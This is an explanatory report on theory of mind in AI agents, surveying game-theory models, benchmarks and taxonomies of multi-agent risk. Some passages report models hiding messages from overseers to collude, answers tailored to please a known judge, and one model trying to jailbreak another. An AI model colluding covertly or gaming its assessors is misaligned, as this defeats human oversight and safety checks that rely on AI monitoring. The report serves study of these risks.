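# Multi-agent risks from AI systems with theory of mind: exploitation, conflict escalation and collective misalignment

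## What it means to model another agent's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists have studied it in people and other animals since the 1970s. It now matters for AI too, because AI systems increasingly work as agents, choosing actions in pursuit of a goal with little step-by-step direction. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. An agent that buys computing time for one company may negotiate with an agent that sells it for another, and each will usually do better if it can work out what the other knows, wants and expects. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) names three dangers this ability could bring when AI agents deal with each other: exploitation, the escalation of conflicts, and collective misalignment, in which a group of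 agents produces outcomes its principals do not want. Most of what follows depends on what one agent's model of another contains and how it can be wrong.

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They explicitly set aside whether the chimpanzee's theory was a good one, so an agent can have a theory of mind even if all its inferences about others are wrong.

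Premack and Woodruff's evidence came from a chimpanzee named Sarah, who watched videotapes of a man failing to reach some bananas and then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. But Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she would have done in the man's place, without thinking about what he knew. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this first experiment could not show which explanation was right. Test results for language models raise the same doubt.

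*Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) describes a sharper test from developmental psychology. Children watched two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. The test works because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child could have passed by pointing to it without considering what Sally believed. Every child correctly answered two control questions, about where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning, which showed that they had followed the story. Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, aged about four and a half on average, 23 passed the belief question on both trials. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed it both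 times, and all 16 pointed to where the marble really was.

Describing an AI system as having "beliefs" need not be a claim about its inner life. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, points to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is justified to the extent that doing so helps explain and predict what the system does. By that standard, which is enough for this report, a trading program has a model of a rival if it acts as though the rival expects a low bid and adjusts its own bid accordingly.

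### Orders of theory of mind

Mental states can be about other mental states. Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, Anne may think that Sally thinks so, and Sally may suspect that Anne thinks that. The order of theory of mind measures how deeply mental states are nested in this way. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) defines order 0 as reasoning only about facts of the world, and each higher order as modeling reasoning of the order below. A child needs order 1 to pass the Sally-Anne test.

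*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) defines the order of theory of mind as the number of times a reasoner switches perspective. If Amy knows that Ben knows that Amy knows about a surprise party, she is using order 2, because she switches from her own view to Ben's and back. Amy's reflections on her own thoughts don't raise the order because they involve no switch. In this logic, a reasoner can only attribute to others a lower order than the one she is using herself, a restriction that causes problems discussed below.

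Premack and Woodruff estimate that people can comfortably follow at most about four levels of nested thoughts about other people's thoughts, and in games people mostly use fewer.

### The recursive best-reply model

To see what depth buys an agent, researchers build simple programs that reason at a fixed maximum order and let them play each other. The skeleton is the same in most of this work. An order-0 agent predicts the other from past frequencies and replies to that prediction. An order-$k$ agent works out what an order-$(k-1)$ opponent would do and replies to that:

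$$a_i^{(0)} = \arg\max_{a_i} \sum_{a_j} f_j(a_j)\,u_i(a_i,a_j)$$

$$a_i^{(k)} = \arg\max_{a_i}\; u_i\big(a_i,\hat a_j^{(k-1)}\big) \quad \text{for } k \ge 1$$

Here $i$ is the agent making the choice and $j$ is the other agent. Their possible actions are $a_i$ and $a_j$, and $u_i(a_i,a_j)$ is the payoff to $i$ when they take those actions. The frequency $f_j(a_j)$ is the share of past rounds in which $j$ chose $a_j$, and $\arg\max$ gives the action that maximizes the expression after it. The superscript on $a_i^{(k)}$ is the order at which $i$ is reasoning. The action $i$ predicts for $j$ is $\hat a_j^{(k-1)}$, which $i$ finds by running the same calculation from $j$'s perspective at order $k-1$.

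The calculation therefore starts at the lowest order with a frequency count of past moves, then switches to the other player's perspective at each higher order. If $k$ is even, the agent counts the opponent's moves, and if $k$ is odd, it counts its own, because the opponent has been watching those.

In a simple game, a hider chooses the left or right door and a seeker opens one of them. The seeker scores a point for finding the hider, and otherwise the hider scores the point. In the last twenty rounds, the hider has chosen the left door thirteen times, or 65%. An order-0 seeker therefore values the left door at 0.65 points and the right door at 0.35, and looks left. An order-1 hider predicts this and hides on the right. An order-2 seeker predicts the hider's reasoning, looks right, and finds the hider.

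But suppose the hider isn't thinking about the seeker and goes left 65% of the time. The clever seeker now opens the wrong door most of the time. *Reading wild minds*, a study of seven primate species, included an opponent like this among several others. It hid fruit in its left or right hand following a sequence with exactly this bias.

| Chance of finding the hider next round | Hider reasons at order 1 | Hider goes left 65% of the time from habit |
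|---|---|---|
| Order-0 seeker (looks left) | 0% | 65% |
| Order-2 seeker (looks right) | 100% | 35% |
| Seeker who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

Over sixty rounds against the habitual hider, a seeker who always uses order 0 can expect 39 finds, and one who always uses order 2 can expect 21. Tossing a coin would give 30. A deeper model can therefore be less accurate, and order 2, the most elaborate model in the table, does worse than no model because it assumes reasoning that the hider never did.

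The strict rule, in which a level-$k$ agent assumes that everyone else is at level $k-1$, appears in the machine learning literature, for example in *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (2019). The table shows its weakness. A more sensible agent would keep several models of the opponent and trust whichever has been predicting well. The competing simulated agents in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) work this way. An agent holds a confidence $c_k$, between 0 and 1, in each order $k$ above 0. It blends the predictions of the different orders, giving weight $c_k$ to order $k$ and $1-c_k$ to the lower orders. A wrong prediction multiplies $c_k$ by $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the agent's learning speed. A correct prediction raises $c_k$ only if no lower order of theory of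 mind would have made the same prediction.

In the two-door game, suppose the order-2 seeker starts with $c_2 = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, leaving out order 1 for simplicity. It puts the chance of "left" at $0.1 \times 0.65 = 0.065$, so it checks the right-hand door and misses. Its confidence halves to 0.45, while its estimate of the hider's habit of choosing left, updated at the same learning speed, rises from 0.65 to 0.825. The chance of "left" is now $0.55 \times 0.825 \approx 0.45$, still under a half, so it checks the right-hand door again. If the hider stays left again, confidence drops to 0.225, the chance of "left" rises to about 0.71, and the seeker goes back to looking left. Two misses do little harm in a children's game, but they are more serious where the first mistake is the one that matters.

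Even these agents make a subtler error. They predict an opponent by asking what they would do in its place, so each one assumes that its opponent learns at its own speed. In rock-paper-scissors, this assumption did little harm to their performance. In a variant where each move loses to two others, an order-1 agent did noticeably better when the assumption was true.

### How much depth is worth

De Weerd and colleagues had agents play rock-paper-scissors in trials of twenty games and averaged the results over 500 trials. Order-1 agents mostly beat order-0 agents, and order-2 agents beat order-1 agents by a slightly smaller margin. Order-3 agents had only a small edge over order-2 agents. Order-4 agents had none over order-3 agents, and there the faster learner tended to win. Three possible moves might leave no room for a fourth distinct prediction, so they tried a version with five moves,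 but order-3 agents still gained little. The pattern also held in a bidding game with several rounds.

Human players seem to stop at a similar depth. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) reports that when Colin Camerer and colleagues fitted a recursive model to a large body of human play, the average depth was 1.5 levels. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) defines level 1 in this tradition as $L_1 = BR(L_0)$, a best reply ($BR$) to level 0, which is a set of basic strategies the modeller must specify in advance. Such a level-1 player attributes no beliefs to anybody, so it is closer to order 0 as defined above. An average of 1.5 levels therefore corresponds, if anything, to less than order 1.5.

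Whether people use this ability depends on what they think they are facing. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, analysed 26 people who played sixty-round sessions against programs of order 0, 1 and 2, and against a random sequence with a 65% bias. Participants thought they were playing hide-and-seek against other people in half the sessions and choosing between two slot machines in the other half, but the opponents were the same programs. Counting right answers minus wrong ones, participants finished 1.79 points ahead on average in hide-and-seek and 1.28 points behind at the slot machines. Against the biased sequence the cover story made no difference, as one would expect if there is no mind to model. These are small margins over sixty rounds, and the loss at the slot machines only just reached statistical significance. Still, participants did worse against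 programs that modelled them when they did not suspect they were facing a mind.

Programs of this family are still in use. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses them as opponents for testing language models, and describes agents whose state grows with depth, from 2 numbers at order 0 to 13 at order 1 and 37 at order 2.

### When interests agree and when they conflict

Hide-and-seek is a zero-sum setting, where whatever one side gains, the other loses. The payoffs above add up to one point, but taking half a point off each player would make them add up to zero without changing anyone's choices. In a common-interest setting, the other extreme, the parties rank all the outcomes the same way, like two people on a bad phone line who only want to reconnect. Most dealings between agents with different principals fall in between and are called mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly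 agree and partly conflict.

Suppose a seller's agent will take anything above $60 for an item and a buyer's agent will pay anything up to $100. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, but they disagree about which price. A sale at $70 leaves the seller $10 better off and the buyer $30 better off; at $90 the gains are reversed. All of these sales lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Walking away without a deal is not on the frontier, since both could have done better. In a zero-sum game the two sides have no shared interest, so every outcome is on the frontier and none wastes gains that both could have had.

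The type of setting also changes what happens to the agent with the worse model. In a second set of simulations, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, paired agents of orders 0 to 4 in every combination for 512 rounds. In hide-and-seek, the deeper agent came out ahead in every unequal pairing, though its advantage shrank as the gap in order widened. Order-0 agents almost always mispredicted an order-1 opponent's next move. De Weerd and colleagues found less benefit from depth, as their order-4 agents gained nothing over order 3. The two groups' agents learn by different rules, so neither result should be treated as general.

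The other game was "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to end up in the same place but each prefers a different one. Devaine and colleagues treat it as the cooperative case, although it is mixed-motive by the definition above. The shallower agent was not fooled in this game, and order-1 agents did best when their partner was deeper than they were. Going beyond order 2 brought no benefit. The pairs that failed to settle on a meeting place were two order-0 agents and two order-1 agents. Two order-2 agents succeeded through a lucky mistake. Each had to assume that the other was shallower, so both were wrong, but one took its partner for order 0 and the other took its partner for order 1, and they coordinated as an unequal pair would.

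The standard mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below give the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes not on the Pareto frontier.

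Theory of mind does not help a player choose in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If you think the other player will cooperate with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $3q$ to you and defecting is worth $5q + (1-q) = 1+4q$, which is larger for every $q$. Defecting therefore remains the best choice however many levels deep you reason about what each player thinks the other will do.

Repetition changes this, because your choice today can affect the other player's choice tomorrow. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the other player starts by cooperating, then copies your previous move. Cooperating throughout earns you 30 points, while defecting throughout earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the rest. Against someone who always cooperates, cooperating throughout still earns 30, but defecting throughout earns 50. You therefore need to know which opponent you face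 to choose well, but the two behave identically as long as you cooperate. A player who knows enough about how the other adapts can even extort them, steering them into accepting the smaller share of the gains from cooperation.

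## Whether language models can model one another

The agents described so far were small programs whose designers chose each one's order of theory of mind. Many of today's AI agents run on large language models, which learn to predict text and have no theory of mind built in. People who say that language models have one anyway can mean three things: that a model answers questions about beliefs correctly, that something inside it represents those beliefs, or that it uses them to act well against a partner. A model can do one of these and fail at another. The third ability matters most for the dangers Nguyen lists, because a model has to act on another agent's beliefs to exploit it.

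### Scores on belief tests

Early results looked impressive. Nguyen's survey in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), reports that GPT-4 matched children aged seven to ten on one set of tests and adults on some standard tasks, such as false belief and irony. In one study, language models outperformed people at order 6, beyond the roughly four levels that people follow comfortably.

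The scores then turned out to be fragile. Tomer Ullman made changes that look trivial to a person to tasks that GPT-3 had passed, and GPT-3 failed them (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, 2026). Suppose, for example, that Anne's box is made of glass. Sally can now see the marble when she comes back, so she will look in the box, but a model that has only learned how this story usually goes will still answer "basket". Researchers responded with harder tests whose questions could not have been in the training data. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly above chance on one of these tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

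De Haan and colleagues revisited the rewording problem with reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They wrote new versions of Ullman's changes in case the published ones were in the training data. The reasoning models handled the changes better. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more consistently, and see no sign of a new way of reasoning about minds.

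*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions covering 46 kinds of task. Llama-2 models from 2023 got about half right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. On the older kinds of task, average accuracy for most questions is now between 90% and 100%, so those tests barely separate current models. On questions about what another person can perceive, the median was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, which may partly explain the low scores. GPT-5.1's score should also be treated with some caution, because it drafted most of the questions, and the researchers revised or dropped questions where its answers disagreed with the human annotators'.

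### Beliefs inside the model

A model could answer these questions correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. To check, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts what a character believes from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading). A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so if it works on new stories, the activations must already contain information about the character's beliefs in an easily readable form.

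*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applied such probes to two points of view, the protagonist's and that of an "oracle" who knows everything. The probes could read both, but with varying accuracy and a bias towards the oracle. That bias weakens the result, since the oracle's beliefs are just the facts of the story, and reading them out is like passing the Sally-Anne control question about where the marble really is. According to Nguyen's survey, even the tiny Pythia-70m represents the oracle's view accurately, and probes do better on larger and fine-tuned models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) did find that many components of LLaVA-Next-Video, a video-and-text model, represent the protagonist's belief linearly.

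The model might not use information that a probe can read. Researchers can check this by steering, which means pushing the activations in the direction the probe has found and seeing whether the model's answers change. Nguyen reports that steering significantly changes answers to questions about true and false beliefs. So the representations affect what a model answers, but these experiments don't show that they affect how it acts toward a partner.

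### Predicting a partner without adapting to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named the two abilities at issue. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, or report its beliefs, when asked. Functional theory of mind is acting well on a model of another agent. They score the literal kind by counting wrong predictions and the functional kind by regret, the number of points an agent gives up compared with the best possible play against that particular partner:

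$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is what the agent earned in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best strategy would have earned. An agent with zero regret has played perfectly. Riemer and colleagues require only that the agent play as well as it would with an explicit model of its partner, whether or not it has one.

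Riemer and colleagues used a very easy test, in which a language model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. The model earns a point for a win and loses one for a defeat. If the partner always plays rock, the model should notice and stick to paper. They also had each model predict the partner's next move, and calculated how much it would have lost if it had played the move that beats each prediction.

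| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Points lost per round | Points lost per round if it had followed its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Mixtral correctly predicted its partner's move in almost every round, yet it earned about 46 points out of a possible 100. Acting on its predictions would have earned it about 95. Llama-2 did little better than choosing at random, which loses one point per round on average. Giving the models more help didn't close the gap. Mixtral still lost about 0.64 points per round when its prompt included a prediction of the partner's move. Llama-3 70B lost 0.24 points per round even when its prompt included the partner's actual next move. That was about three times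 as much as the counting program lost, which had no such help.

By contrast, the DeepSeek model, the only one in the table trained to reason before answering, played slightly better than the counting program but predicted barely two thirds of the moves. It would have done much worse if it had trusted those predictions. Literal scores can therefore overstate or understate how well a model plays. The DeepSeek model also played well only with predictable partners. Against one that reacted to its moves in the style of tit-for-tat, it lost 0.906 points per round.

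### What newer models can do

The best models can now usually exploit a simple partner. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same programs. The three models won more often than the people did against programs with a fixed pattern, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner. A weaker open model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on. Neither the people nor any of the models made progress against the most complex of the fixed patterns.

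Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The program for humans counted how often the opponent had made each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each move followed each other move, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even larger table. The AI players' programs therefore modelled the opponent in more detail, but none of the programs allowed for an opponent that was modelling them in turn, so in the terms used above every player, human or AI, was at order 0. Wang and colleagues say the fitted programs are only hypotheses about how the players chose, but they fit with the fact that everyone found it harder to beat opponents that adapted.

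Models can reason much more deeply about an opponent when they are told how deeply it reasons. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move, so a player's move reveals its depth. In one game, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points, with a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 below the other player and 8 for being exactly 1 below. A level-0 player, who doesn't consider the opponent, names 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, which earns 92, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Given a description of the opponent's depth, the four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, stayed accurate up to level 10. But when they had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's earlier moves, accuracy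 fell sharply, by different amounts in different games. Deployed agents normally have to infer depth too, since their counterparts don't tell them how they reason.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied how this sort of inference goes wrong. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the table above, against five kinds of fixed opponent. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, they interrupted it and measured which kind of opponent it rated most likely and whether it was leaning towards cooperating or defecting. Its view of the opponent usually settled first, and its choice of move settled later, near the end of the reasoning.

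Reasoning helped the model against an opponent that always cooperates. The model identified this opponent 2% of the time before reasoning and 88% of the time afterwards, and the probability it gave to the best move, defecting, rose from 27% to 83%. Reasoning made the model's choices worse against tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move. The model still identified tit-for-tat about 50% of the time, but the probability it gave to the best move, cooperating, fell from 71% to 35%. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up wrong about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right answer earlier and then abandoned it.

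This mistake is hard to undo because, as long as you keep defecting, tit-for-tat behaves exactly like an opponent that always defects. After a few rounds of mutual defection, the model increasingly took its partner for a permanent defector, so it defected, which added another round of the same evidence. Tirapongprasert and colleagues showed the model only the last ten rounds, which sometimes weren't enough to tell the two strategies apart. Cooperating would have tested the model's belief, but it grew more confident as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

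The model didn't always need to identify its opponent correctly to choose the best move. It recognised random play only 26% of the time, yet gave the best response, defecting, a probability of 87% because it tended to defect when unsure. Its written reasoning was also incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a tool that lists the words a model is close to producing at each point. In about 70% of rounds, they found words related to punishment or exploitation that the model never wrote. But the tool lists twenty candidates at every position, so it is fairly easy for at least one such word to appear somewhere in a round.

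Tracking what a partner knows is a separate difficulty. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave two instances of the same model different professions and had each pick one of four words. The goal was to pick the same word without communicating. For a beekeeper and a candlemaker, the words might be "hive", "wick", "wax" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "wax" is the sensible choice. If only the beekeeper knows, it should pick "wick", because the candlemaker has no reason to think of bees. If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and pick "house".

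Gemini 3.1 Pro matched in the expected way nearly every time when both players knew and when only one did. Most of the other 13 models, all smaller, did so only 20% to 30% of the time when one player knew. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. The models typically erred by treating private knowledge as shared, which is roughly the mistake a child makes by pointing to Anne's box in the Sally-Anne test.

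In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the widest reported gap between models' ability to say what other agents know and their ability to act on it. They put two or more agents in a simulated house, gave each one private information and a limited number of messages, and set them joint tasks, such as placing an object that only one of them could identify. Afterwards they asked the agents what the others knew. On the hard tasks, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, averaged 45% on these questions, but none of them succeeded on all three attempts at any task.

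Those two figures aren't measured the same way, since one is an average and the other requires three successes in a row. On single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks, which still leaves a large gap. But Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks largely from examples that current models had failed to complete, including two of the seven tested, which partly explains the low completion rate. On the standard tasks, both averages are about 19%, and the two Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions. How the agents failed is more informative. Of 40 failures the researchers read, 37 involved breakdowns such as an agent telling its partner something only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess.

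### Recognising which model is on the other side

Language models behave differently from one another, so an agent could benefit from knowing which one it is dealing with. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) call the ability to identify and adapt to a conversation partner "interlocutor awareness". They tested it on five model families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. One model read a single response from another and chose the other model's family from a list. The researchers used maths solutions and code to represent reasoning patterns, summaries and dialogue to represent linguistic style, and answers to political and moral questions to represent alignment preferences.

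Models were best at recognising their own family. Among other families, they had moderate success only with GPT, probably because other models' training data contains so much GPT-written text. GPT was recognisable by its style and reasoning, Llama mainly by its style, and DeepSeek by its reasoning and preferences. Expressed values were a stronger clue for Claude than for other families. Models with stronger reasoning were somewhat better at recognising other families.

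Choi and colleagues conclude that models "reliably" identify their own family, which seems too strong. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a family's texts that a model identified with the share of its guesses for that family that were right. On maths, GPT models scored 0.37 at identifying GPT texts. If the five families were equally common, a model that always answered "GPT" would identify every GPT text, be right one time in five, and score 0.33. Many models correctly identified over 90% of their own family's texts, but a model that habitually guessed its own family would do that too.

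Recognition also depended on when the writer was released. Readers identified the correct family 33.8% of the time when the writer had come out before the reader's training data ended. For newer writers the figure was 14.9%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five families. Choi and colleagues point out that models with web search might be able to look up newer models.

In three case studies, Choi and colleagues examined how a model uses its partner's identity. They told the model who its partner was, so the experiments show adaptation but don't test recognition.

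In a cooperative task, a model wrote an explanation of a maths problem for another model to use, and was told the solver's name only some of the time. Naming the solver raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%, apparently because they got more structured explanations, but made almost no difference to strong ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well whether or not it was told the name.

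Another study had a model answer each question twice, once after being told which model would judge the answer and once without being told. In most pairings, the judge preferred the informed answer. DeepSeek was an exception when it judged its own answers, because the informed version won only 63 times for every 100 wins by the other. The general result is a problem for developers who use one model to train or assess another, because the assessed model may learn to please that judge without getting any better.

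The last concerned safety, with one model trying to get another to produce content it was supposed to refuse. Knowing which model it faced made no significant difference overall, which Choi and colleagues attributed to the models' strong safeguards. Models that had adapted more to their judges also tended to gain more from knowing their target, with a correlation of 0.394. That accounts for about 16% of the variation among a handful of models, so it's at most a reason to run a larger study.

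### Why an AI partner is different from a human one

Language models learn about people from what people write. They have less information about other AIs, but some things about other AIs are easier to predict. Models learn from overlapping text, some of it written by other models, and may end up with similar habits. Wang and colleagues found a sign of this in rock-paper-scissors. The program that described any one of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 could also predict the other two with little loss of accuracy, even though two different companies made those models. The program that described human play was significantly worse at predicting the AIs. An agent may therefore predict another AI quite well by assuming it will act as the agent itself would, but will make avoidable mistakes if it expects the AI to behave like a person.

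De Weerd and colleagues' agents wrongly assumed that every opponent learned at their own speed. In the extreme case, where the agents are copies of the same model, that error should mostly disappear. But copies can have different instructions and information, so an agent can know exactly how its partner reasons and still be wrong about what the partner knows. In Rocca and colleagues' word game, every pair consisted of two instances of one model, and most pairs still failed to match when neither knew the other's profession.

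How a partner plays also depends on what it thinks it is facing. Devaine and colleagues' human players did worse against the same programs when they thought they were playing slot machines. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tests for a similar effect in AI, using a game in which everyone names a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If you expect an average of 50, you should say 33. If you expect everyone else to say 33, you should say 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. Models were told that their opponents were humans, other AIs, or AIs like themselves. If the title is right that models rate themselves as more rational than people, then a label can change how a model plays before its opponent has made a move. An agent that knows it faces an AI may also model how that AI models other AIs.

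### The pattern-matching objection

Sceptics say that good scores come from matching patterns in the training text, and there is decent evidence for this. Zhang and Sarkar cite two other studies from 2026. In one, performance dropped sharply when researchers replaced well-known games with randomly generated payoff tables. In the other, models kept playing the textbook strategy after a change in the payoffs had made it wrong. It is also hard to settle whether a model is "really" modelling its opponent, because it's unclear what would count. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used two AI systems to classify the reasons that models gave for their moves. The two disagreed in 424 cases, largely over what counts as opponent modelling. One of them, Gemini, counted it only if the player had explicitly stated a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy.

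The usual reply is that only behaviour matters for risk. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, and Riemer and colleagues want to define the ability by the problem it solves, regardless of how the system solves it. This seems right as far as harm is concerned. If a purchasing agent talks another company's agent into a bad contract, that company loses the same amount whether the purchasing agent understood the other agent or imitated negotiations from its training data.

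But the objection still matters for predicting untested behaviour. An agent that relies on familiar patterns may look competent in every standard game but misjudge its partner when the payoffs change, so evaluators need games that the model can't have seen. A model that understands its partner poorly is also not necessarily safe. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiments, the model mistook a partner that would have returned its cooperation for one that never would, and kept defecting.

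## How failures between AI agents are classified

The model in that last experiment gave up points that it and its partner could both have had. Preventing such losses requires knowing what kind of failure is involved. Agents that share a goal may only need a way to communicate, but agents with rival goals may use it to lie. Researchers have classified these failures in several ways since 2025, sometimes using the same word for different things.

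### Nguyen's three risks

Nguyen separates the risks that theory of mind poses to a model's users from those that arise between agents. The risks between agents are exploitation, catastrophic conflict escalation and collective misalignment, and Nguyen bases each on a few earlier studies.

Exploitation occurs when one agent models another better than the other models it, and uses that advantage to gain at the other's expense. Nguyen cites Mukobi and colleagues (2023), who found some language models highly exploitable in a variant of the board game Diplomacy. He also cites Perez and colleagues (2022), who used language models to provoke bad behaviour in other language models. He infers from this that agents could coax each other into giving up data or control.

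Nguyen's evidence of escalation comes mainly from war games run by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which models playing rival nations escalated unpredictably, sometimes to nuclear strikes. He adds that AI players beat people at Diplomacy but are poor at deceiving and persuading. He suggests that better theory of mind could make them more effective in a conflict.

The entry on collective misalignment starts from the argument by Anwar and colleagues (2024) that aligning each agent separately does not guarantee an aligned group. Nguyen's examples come from Motwani and colleagues (2024) and Mathew and colleagues (2024), whose models hid messages in innocent-looking text to collude under supervision. Such collusion would undermine safety methods in which one AI checks another.

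Nguyen's account does not indicate that any of these studies measured theory of mind or compared agents with more and less of it. He mostly writes that agents with advanced theory of mind "might" or "could" do these things. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the studies more fully but reports no such measurement or comparison either. Rivera and colleagues compared five off-the-shelf models. Motwani and colleagues found that more capable models hid messages better, but these models differ from less capable ones in many ways besides theory of mind. The hidden messages also got through more often when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, but this difference in knowledge doesn't show how well the agents reason about what others know.

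*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests theory of mind directly. A model has to give characters in a simulated environment particular beliefs, and it can do so only by sending them from room to room so that they see some events and miss others. Nguyen's three risks are best read as hypotheses about what agents with this kind of skill would do to each other.

### Two questions about goals

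Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classify failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree, rather than by the agents' abilities. If we want cooperation and the agents have the same objective, a failure to cooperate is miscoordination. If their objectives differ but overlap, the failure is conflict. When we want agents to compete, as rival sellers should, cooperation between them is collusion. The classification has no category for failed cooperation between agents with directly opposed objectives, because agents in a zero-sum setting have no shared gains to miss.

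Conflict here covers any mixed-motive outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, including overfishing a lake as well as war. By this definition, the model that mistook tit-for-tat for a permanent defector was in a conflict, even though the only cause was its mistaken belief.

Miscoordination is a failure between agents that have a common goal, meaning they win or lose together. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves don't have a common goal in this sense. People rarely share a goal that exactly, but AI agents can, because one company can give several of them the same objective. They may still choose incompatible strategies, fail to learn which agent's action caused a good result, or have too little contact to learn each other's habits. In a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can prepare an agent without knowing its opponent, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees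 a certain payoff against anyone, but an agent that has to match a partner has no such guarantee.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated driving. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model's rule works when everyone follows it, so testing the two separately would not have revealed the problem.

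Agents with a common goal can often coordinate by talking. One announces what it will do and the others adjust their plans, since none of them has a reason to lie. When there is no time to talk, they need a convention or a good guess about what the others will do.

Besides the three failures, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, which can contribute to failures whatever the agents' goals:

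- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't, which can lead to deception and failed bargains.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent or connection can alter the behaviour of a whole network.
- Selection pressures: training and competition can favour agents with undesirable traits, such as vengefulness.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to each other can set off unpredictable feedback loops.
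- Commitment and trust: agents that can't make believable promises miss good deals, but those that can may also make believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a group can acquire goals or abilities that none of its members has.
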